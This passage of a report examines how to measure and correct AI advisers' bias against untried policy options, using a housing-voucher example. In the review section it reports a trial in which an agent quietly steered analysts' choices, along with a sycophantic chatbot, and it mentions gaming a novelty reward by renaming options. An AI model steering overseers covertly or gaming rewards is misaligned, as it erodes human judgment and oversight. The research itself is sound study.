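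### How many scenarios the test needs

Suppose the adviser recommends a scheme 50% of the time when it is tried and 40% of the time when it is untried. To detect this gap with 80% probability, using the usual 5% threshold for significance, the evaluator needs about

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.5\times0.5+0.4\times0.4\times1.5)}{(0.5-0.4)^2}\approx 385$$

scenarios in each group, where the second product is simply 0.4 × 0.6. A slightly more exact formula gives about 390. The number grows quickly for smaller gaps, and halving the gap roughly quadruples it.

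These must be different scenarios, not repeated runs of a few. Asking about one city's rent insurance 390 times would measure very precisely what the adviser recommends to that city. It would show little about untried options in general, because something peculiar to that scenario might explain the answer. If an evaluator runs each of *k* scenarios *m* times, and answers to the same scenario have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of observations is

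$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{km}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With 39 scenarios, ten runs each and a correlation of 0.8, the 390 answers are worth only about 48.

*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) applies this principle strictly by treating the scenario as the unit of evidence. Kraishan made 12,350 calls to seven models but used only 30 scenarios, five for each of six biases. One bias was anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it. Asking the models to restate the number before answering reduced the pull in all five anchoring scenarios. But with only five scenarios, the result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057), even though Kraishan ran each one ten times per condition.

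Pairing can reduce the number of scenarios needed. If each scenario appears twice, in separate chats, once with the option described as tried and once as untried, differences between scenarios largely cancel out. Suppose that in 15% of pairs the adviser recommends the option only when it is described as tried, and in 5% only when it is described as untried. The gap is still 10 points, but about 155 scenarios are enough to detect it.

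Writing that many tests by hand would be slow, so Malberg and colleagues had GPT-4o fill the gaps in fixed templates, based on 200 management situations from 25 industry groups. They checked 300 of the resulting tests by hand and found that three had flaws that could affect the logic. They spent less than $800 on model access for the whole project. But all the tests for one bias share a template, so an unintended hint in the template would affect all of them. An evaluator should write several templates and check that their results agree.

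### What existing test suites measure

Malberg and colleagues produced 30,000 tests covering 30 biases and gave them to 20 models. In each status quo test, a manager has two options, one of which is marked as the current arrangement. A second version marks the other option instead. A model shows status quo bias if it favors whichever option is marked. The researchers also reversed the order of the options in a random half of all tests.

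On average, the models strongly preferred change. GPT-4o scored −0.43 on a scale from −1 to 1, where negative scores mean preferring the alternative. Of the 30 biases, only this bias and the tendency to sell rising assets while keeping falling ones had strongly negative average scores.

This is the opposite of the Waterloo result, in which chatbots backed existing plans far more often than new ones. The Waterloo models were older, and they chose points on a scale instead of writing advice to a staffer. A question about a manager weighing an alternative may also imply that something is wrong with the present arrangement. These explanations are guesses, because nobody has run both designs on the same models. But an evaluator who used only one design could get the direction of the bias wrong.

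The size of a score also depends on the formula. Malberg and colleagues most often divide the difference between two answers by the larger answer, so on a seven-point scale a move from 1 to 2 scores 0.5, while a move from 6 to 7 scores 0.14. Kraishan reused some of their tests but divided by the range of the scale, so every one-point move scores 0.17.

Kraishan also kept the sign of each score separate from its size. Averaging absolute scores would make a model biased toward change look the same as one biased toward the status quo. Kraishan did not test status quo bias, but did test framing, the effect of describing the same facts positively or negatively. The seven models showed the opposite framing bias from people, whereas the older models had shown the same bias as people, so results from one generation of models may not hold for the next.

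The *CogBias* suite does include status quo bias, but takes its items from the Malberg set and combines them with 29 other biases in one "judgment" score. Its taxonomy also puts status quo bias and omission bias in a single category. A model's overall score therefore can't show whether the model favours existing arrangements, let alone whether it avoids untried ones. Neither suite varies whether anyone has tried an option, so the housing test would have to add that variation.

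### Using the reversal test on an adviser

An evaluator can use Bostrom and Ord's reversal test without forecasts or matched schemes. If the voucher pays $500 a month, the evaluator asks in one chat whether to raise it to $550 and in another whether to lower it to $450. If the adviser opposes both changes, it has to justify keeping the payment at $500.

The reasoning depends on the best values being rare. At most of the values an amount can take, a small change in one direction would be an improvement, so it would be a coincidence if the present amount were one of the few exceptions. Larger changes weaken the test, because a wide range is more likely to contain a best value.

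An adviser can meet the challenge by giving a good reason to keep the status quo. Bostrom and Ord give the example of the United States keeping its old units of measurement, since the cost of switching might outweigh the benefits of the metric system. Risk can also be a reason, but only if the expected harm from surprises exceeds the expected gain. Uncertainty alone does not favour the present amount, because a change can also turn out better than expected.

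Bostrom and Ord designed a second version, the double reversal test, partly to deal with switching costs. In their example, poison in the water supply lowers everyone's intelligence, and people use a safe gene therapy to offset the damage. Years later the poison begins to disappear, so intelligence will rise above its original level. Hardly anyone would add new poison to prevent this. Someone who welcomes the rise now would have had little reason to oppose the same rise at the start.

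Suppose a charity stops giving voucher tenants $50 a month, and the city raises the voucher by $50 to replace it. Later, the charity resumes its payments. If the adviser then recommends keeping the higher voucher, tenants end up with $50 a month more than they originally had, at the city's expense. If the adviser opposed the same increase before the charity stopped paying, it must explain what has changed. But keeping the higher voucher requires no action, so a preference for inaction could also cause the inconsistency.

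Language models allow a more direct check that would be difficult with people. The evaluator can tell one copy of the adviser that the voucher currently pays $500 and another that it pays $600, then ask both to choose the best amount from the same list. A study of Californian electricity customers, which Bostrom and Ord describe, made a similar comparison. Customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. Among those with reliable service, about 60% chose to keep it and 6% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. In the other group, 58% chose to keep their service and 6% chose the reliable one. The customers may have adapted to the service they had lived with, whereas the two copies of the adviser differ only in what the evaluator has told them.

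The test applies only to amounts, so it cannot cover a new scheme such as rent insurance, though the list can include amounts that no city has ever paid.

### Backtests on options that were once untried

A test with invented schemes shows whether an adviser is consistent, but not whether its caution would have led to better results. A backtest can check this with a real option that was once untried. The evaluator finds a model whose training data ends before the results came in, gives it the information that officials had, and compares its advice with what happened. For example, a model with data up to mid-2020 could advise on whether Greece should let a learning system allocate Covid tests at its borders.

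The results must not leak into the model or the question. A web page may keep its original date after someone updates it, and developers may fine-tune a model on text from after its stated cut-off. The evaluator should ask the model directly what happened and check whether it does suspiciously well on famous cases. The question can also give the answer away, since people seldom ask about a forgotten proposal from 2020.

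That leads to a more serious problem, which is that successes are often better documented than failures. Suppose cities once proposed 100 untried housing schemes, of which 20 worked, and that 18 of the successes and 12 of the failures left enough documents for a backtest. An adviser that recommended every scheme would be right in 60% of the 30 documented cases, but in only 20% of all 100. One that rejected every scheme would be right in 40% of the documented cases, but in 80% of all 100. The backtest would therefore make sound caution look like bias. Evaluators can avoid this by drawing options from lists compiled before the results were known, such as trial registers, grant applications or bills before a parliament.

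Even with a complete list, nobody knows how the rejected schemes would have done. Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026) argue in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* that, for the same reason, ordinary accuracy scores cannot validate simulations that use language models to represent a population. Randomised trials supply some of the missing outcomes by showing what happened both with and without a scheme, so backtests should rely on trials where possible.

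Backtesting advice on slow-acting policies also requires old models. Checking a model's advice on a pension reform against ten years of results requires a model whose training data ends ten years ago, and such a model would be far weaker than any adviser a government would use today. Backtests of recent models can therefore cover only options with quick results, where trying something new is also least risky.

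### Removing a good action from an agent's data

To test an agent trained by reinforcement learning, the evaluator can build a simulator and set the true value of every action. For example, a simulated doctor treats thousands of simulated patients by a fixed rule, which produces a set of case records. The evaluator then deletes every case that involved one particular good treatment, trains the agent on the rest and lets it treat new simulated patients.

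Restoring the deleted cases a few at a time shows how much evidence the agent needs before it switches treatments. Suppose the usual treatment saves 60% of patients and has 900 records, while the deleted one saves 75%. An agent that ranks treatments by the lower confidence bound from the sepsis example, with *c* = 1, would switch after about 30 restored records if those records matched the true survival rate. If the deleted treatment saved only 65%, the agent would need about 145. Plotting this number against the treatment's advantage shows how much better the treatment must be for the agent to choose it at each amount of data.

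If the agent has no records of a treatment, it needs some other basis for judging it. The evaluator can provide one by deleting the records for a dose in the middle of a range, which leaves the results for the doses on either side. Suppose doses 1, 2, 4 and 5 save 50%, 60%, 60% and 50% of patients. A smooth curve through these points puts dose 3 at about 63%. An agent that uses this pattern will choose dose 3, but one that treats each dose as a separate action never will.

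If every deleted treatment were good, the test would reward recklessness, so some simulators must contain a bad one. Suppose dose 3 saves 63% of patients in some simulators but only 40% in others, and the records look identical. Avoiding dose 3 loses about 3 patients in 100 in the first kind, and choosing it loses 20 in 100 in the second. Choosing it is better on average only if the good version is more than six times as common as the bad one. The evaluator has to justify that ratio with real evidence, such as how often the response to similar drugs follows a smooth curve. Without that evidence, the test shows how the agent handles a missing treatment but not whether it is too cautious.

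## How to correct the bias without rewarding novelty

Once a test shows that an adviser applies too strict a standard to untried options, an office can try to change the adviser or adjust for its bias. Researchers have studied remedies much less than the biases themselves. Lee and colleagues point out that the earlier comparison of omission bias in people and models did not test any remedies. Most of the evidence therefore concerns related biases, and some remedies are supported only by arithmetic.

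### Asking for the case for change

The easiest remedy is to add a sentence to the prompt, such as a request for the strongest case for replacing the voucher. Psychologists have long used "considering the opposite" to correct people's judgements, and *Could you be wrong* (2025) proposes a similar prompt to get a model to examine its own thinking.

Such prompts reduce some biases but not others. *CogBias* added corrective instructions to questions for three models. The instructions made the models much less likely to choose an option because of its place in a list, but slightly worsened judgement biases, the group that includes status quo bias. On those, the models' answers matched the ones they gave without a bias trigger 4.4% less often. In the business strategy study, too, better prompts hardly changed the favoured answers.

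Another drawback of asking only for the case for change is that a model can write a persuasive case for almost any scheme. A persuasive case for rent insurance is therefore weak evidence that it is good policy. It is safer to ask for the strongest case for each option and have the adviser judge them together.

Some evidence supports judging options together. *Mimicry without understanding* had ChatGPT accept or reject six lotteries after reading how people had behaved in similar choices. When the model judged all six at once, people's behaviour affected its answers only where the possible gain and loss were equal, so that expected value favoured neither accepting nor rejecting. Precedent was then only a tie-breaker, which is roughly what it should be when it carries no other information.

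### Options, then estimates, then a rule

An office can also split the task into three steps. It first asks the adviser for a long list of options, because a list brings up options that a request for one idea would miss. It then has the adviser estimate each option's effects in a new chat. Finally, it applies a decision rule that it wrote before seeing the estimates.

When the office asks an AI adviser for estimates, it should hide which scheme is in place and which one it prefers. *Fin-Bias* (2026) describes a case in which a Llama model was given a financial analyst's report on a company and repeated the analyst's rating. With the rating removed, the model reasoned more independently and gave a different one. This is a single example, but hiding a preference does no harm. The office should still tell the adviser whether anyone has tried a scheme, because that affects how wide the range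 of likely results should be.

The office should apply the rule itself, in a spreadsheet, because models in the bandit experiments often didn't follow their own calculations. A written rule also makes it easier to see when an option has been given unjustified extra weight. If the rule is to maximise expected value, and the adviser estimates 65 households for insurance and 60 for the voucher, recommending the voucher would contradict its own figures.

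But if the adviser's estimate for insurance is too low, the rule will faithfully turn a biased estimate into a biased recommendation.

### Correcting for the excess premium

If the adviser still chooses between the schemes, the office can offset the unjustified part of the premium it measured. Suppose a test finds that the adviser requires 3 extra households per 100 before it recommends an untried housing scheme. If only 1 of those is justified, because a failed scheme would take months to wind up, the office would offset the other 2.

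Suppose insurance has a forecast of 62 and a tested rival has one of 60. The advantage of 2 exceeds the justified premium, so the city should choose insurance, but the adviser will usually recommend the rival. The office therefore adds 2 to the insurance forecast before asking. This raises the advantage presented to the adviser to 4 and, with *b* = 0.5 as in the earlier example, raises the probability that it recommends insurance from 38% to 62%. If the true forecast were 60.5, the presented advantage would be only 2.5, and the adviser would still usually recommend the rival, as it should. The city should still use 62 in its budget.

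This correction is valid only where someone has measured the premium. The table uses invented premiums to show what happens if the office adds the same 2 points in other policy areas.

| Policy area | Measured premium | Justified premium | Right correction | Premium after adding 2 anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | 3 | 1 | Add 2 | 1 |
| Area with no bias | 1 | 1 | None | −1 |
| Area where the adviser favours untried options | −2 | 1 | Subtract 3 | −4 |

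In the last row, the adviser would recommend untried schemes expected to help up to 4 fewer households per 100 than the tested alternative. A reversal like this is plausible because chatbots backed existing plans in the Waterloo experiment, while the models that Malberg and colleagues tested preferred change. A new version of the same model may also need a different correction.

Two biases can also cancel out. Suppose the adviser demands a premium from untried schemes that is 2 points too high, but also overestimates their effects by 2 points, as language models sometimes did when predicting the results of experiments. Its recommendations are then about right, and removing only the excess premium would make them worse. The office should therefore measure both biases before it corrects either one.

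### Recommending a pilot, with a way to end it

An adviser that may answer only "voucher" or "insurance" must either recommend insurance in full or reject it. If it can also recommend a pilot, a staged rollout or a split between the two, it can act on a promising but uncertain estimate with much less risk. The evidence for this remedy is indirect. In the bandit experiments, making a model try every button once helped more than training it to explore.

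A useful recommendation would specify the trial. For example, the city could offer insurance to 200 households chosen at random in one district, keep 200 similar households on the voucher, and compare the two groups after a year. The city would end the scheme if fewer than 55% of the insured households were still in their homes, and extend it to half the city if more than 70% were.

The size of the pilot depends on what it has to distinguish. In the two-year example, insurance would house either 90 households in 100 or 40. Even 20 households are enough to tell these apart. If the city stops unless at least 12 of the 20 keep their homes, it will wrongly continue the bad version only about 6% of the time and will almost never stop the good one. But if insurance would house 62 in 100 and the voucher houses 60, detecting the difference with 80% probability takes about

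$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.62\times0.38+0.60\times0.40)}{0.02^2}\approx 9{,}300$$

households in each scheme. An adviser that recommends a small pilot here is only postponing the decision. A one-year pilot in good times also can't show whether a recession would empty the insurance fund, so the city would need to limit its liability even after a success.

Before the pilot begins, the city should decide what result would end it, because a pilot becomes an existing plan once it is running. A chatbot that favours existing plans, as the Waterloo chatbots did, could oppose insurance before the pilot and defend it afterwards, even if the pilot had failed.

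### Steering and retraining

Developers can also intervene inside a model. A language model processes a prompt in layers, each of which represents it as a long list of numbers. Steering changes these numbers while the model works. *CogBias* gave models many pairs of prompts. For judgement biases, one prompt in each pair said that "prior examples of similar situations often provide reliable indicators", and the other said that they do not. The average difference between the resulting numbers gives a direction **v**, which the researchers then subtracted:

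$$\mathbf{h}'=\mathbf{h}-\alpha\mathbf{v}$$

Here **h** is the list of numbers at one layer, and α sets the strength of the correction. This direction is close to the one we would want for an adviser that relies too much on precedent, although the test questions covered biases such as anchoring, not the treatment of untried options.

Steering reduced biased answers to the judgement questions by about 28%, averaged over a Llama and a Qwen model. Llama's scores on 25 tests of other abilities fell by less than one percentage point, but Qwen's fell by 19. Random directions worked nearly as well as learned ones, and directions learned for one family of biases worked about as well on the others. So steering may have reduced bias partly by disturbing the models in general. Steering also requires access to a model's internals, which an office using a commercial chatbot doesn't have.

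Retraining can make a model try new things more often. Schmied and colleagues did this by rewarding a small model for pressing untried buttons. But such training may not carry over to other subjects, since Brand and colleagues' training on laptops mostly failed to help with tablets.

### Whether human review catches a lean

Governments usually count on an official to correct bad advice. Similarly, people usually assume that experts working with an AI agent still make the important decisions (Anthropic, *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls*, 2026). Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in a randomised trial (*Who's Aligned to Whom*).

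Fifty analysts trained in estimating the effects of policies worked for about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. They had to estimate how much an advisory programme had helped the farms in a fictional cooperative, then recommend whether to expand or end the programme. The board wanted a productivity gain of about 3% to 4%, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026).

*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists four decisions the analysts made, each with two defensible options. The analysts could measure yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost, and compare farms' adjusted levels or their changes over time. They could cover all members or only enrolled farms, and weight farms equally or by production. A coin flip secretly determined which option the agent would favour for each decision and for the final recommendation. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten,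 ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that the agent had instructions to stay honest and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

On the four analytical decisions, the analysts followed the agent's lean 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. An option was about 72 percentage points more likely to be chosen when the agent favoured it than when it favoured the alternative. The agent's lean on the final recommendation had a smaller effect of 17 points, which was not statistically significant. But the four earlier leans alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, while always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. This result was exploratory, but the mechanism is simple, because the choice of measure can determine whether a programme reaches the board's target. A housing office could likewise reach different conclusions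 depending on whether it counted evictions prevented per household or per dollar.

The analysts' own accounts rarely revealed this influence. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's points, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

Both options were defensible, so following the agent was not in itself a mistake. The agent also had instructions to take a side, and the analysts were trained in the methods but new to farming. But KIberblick reports that an agent with no assigned lean chose the same five options in 91% of runs. So an ordinary adviser can also have consistent leans, and if one of them is towards tested schemes, an official's approval may do little to correct it.

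Working without AI would not be the answer either. IT之家 reports that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws, compared with 6% of those done with it.

Reviewers who look only for errors will miss bias, because a biased analysis can be technically sound. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) gave AI analysts opposing personas, and they reached opposing conclusions from the same data. Of 160 analyses, 137 passed an AI review for major errors, and the pass rates of the two personas did not differ significantly. Human reviewers also found most of the analyses they checked sound. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), AI peer review did not remove the differences between analyses. The analyses converged somewhat, apparently because the AI analysts imitated the examples they saw, but imitation is a poor remedy for overreliance on precedent.

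Having officials form their own view before seeing the adviser's may not help. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a randomised study of 48 physicians who classified heart sounds with an AI whose accuracy the researchers gradually reduced from 90% to zero. Committing to an answer first did not improve performance. In the last stage, physicians who did so were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. In the farming trial, analysts who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed.

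Giving people an AI assistant to help with the checking can also make them miss more errors. *AI is Making People Worse at Spotting Mistakes* (Illingworth, 2026) reports on 416 people who judged an AI's answers. Those working alone caught 36.7% of its errors, while those with an AI assistant caught 20.6%, although their overall accuracy was about the same.

Expertise may help somewhat. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), a study of 20 professionals, those who delegated more were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's work. But in the farming trial, neither experience nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the agent's influence.

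A better check is to make the adviser show how its conclusion depends on its analytic choices. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) argues that overseers must examine the analysis as well as the final decision. Four choices with two options each give 16 possible analyses, which an agent can run quickly. If insurance beats the voucher in 15 of them, the adviser's leanings hardly matter. If it wins in eight, the officials can see that the result depends on the measures and methods used, and they have to decide which ones suit their purpose.

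### How advice can moderate people and still mislead them

A much larger experiment, reported in Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), seems to suggest the opposite. It tested whether flattering chatbots push people further in the direction they already lean. About 1,500 Americans each faced ten of 30 tasks, such as investing money, dividing a prize or judging a policy that raised both incomes and prices. They first said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone or after talking to a chatbot for about three minutes.

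The chatbot was sycophantic, in that 62% of the considerations it raised supported the person's initial leaning. Yet among people who talked to it, the gap between those who had leaned in opposite directions shrank by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. Most of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had predicted the opposite.

This is probably because the other 38% of considerations raised points people had overlooked. The chatbot also made people slightly more accurate on tasks with a correct answer. When the researchers told it to support people's leanings more strongly, the share of supporting considerations rose to 77% and the moderating effect almost disappeared.

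The two results are compatible because people in both experiments moved towards what the AI told them. The chatbot gave arguments on both sides, which drew people away from their first leaning. The farming agent argued for one option, usually before the analyst had taken a position, and drew people towards a coin flip.

Advice can bring people closer together by giving them all the same bias. Suppose one official would spend 40% of the housing budget on insurance and another would spend 60%. An adviser that favours 10% moves each of them a third of the way towards that figure, to 30% and 43%. The gap between them shrinks from 20 points to 13, but their average falls from 50% to 37%. Conlon and Schwardmann's main measure would count this as moderation. Their results give some reassurance that a chatbot won't simply agree with an office that likes its voucher, but they don't show that the chatbot's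 own view of insurance is fair.

### What overcorrection costs

Rewarding an adviser for recommending something new raises the ranking of every untried scheme, including bad ones, although it is the most direct way to reduce the adviser's bias toward precedent. Suppose an office considers untried schemes spread evenly from 20 households per 100 worse than the voucher to 10 better, and the adviser estimates each one correctly.

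| Adviser | Untried schemes it recommends | Average effect per scheme considered |
|---|---|---|
| Requires a 10-point advantage | 0% | 0 |
| Requires a 3-point advantage | 23% | +1.5 |
| Requires no advantage | 33% | +1.7 |
| Gives untried schemes a 5-point bonus | 50% | +1.3 |
| Gives untried schemes a 20-point bonus | 100% | −5.0 |

The table shows the effect in households per 100, compared with keeping the voucher. The excessively cautious adviser can at worst miss every improvement, while the one that gives untried schemes a large enough bonus leaves tenants worse off than if the office had never asked for advice. The table leaves out what the city would learn from each attempt, which would justify a modest bonus for schemes it can test cheaply and stop, provided it intends to evaluate them.

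If raters award the bonus after reading a description, the adviser can also earn it by renaming an existing option, such as calling an online voucher application a "digital-first tenant experience platform". Even when an idea is new, its novelty on paper is a poor guide to its results, as Si and colleagues found when researchers carried out AI-generated ideas. A developer would do better to reward accurate forecasts of trial results, including those for untried schemes. An adviser trained this way would gain nothing by overrating or underrating rent insurance because no city has tried it.
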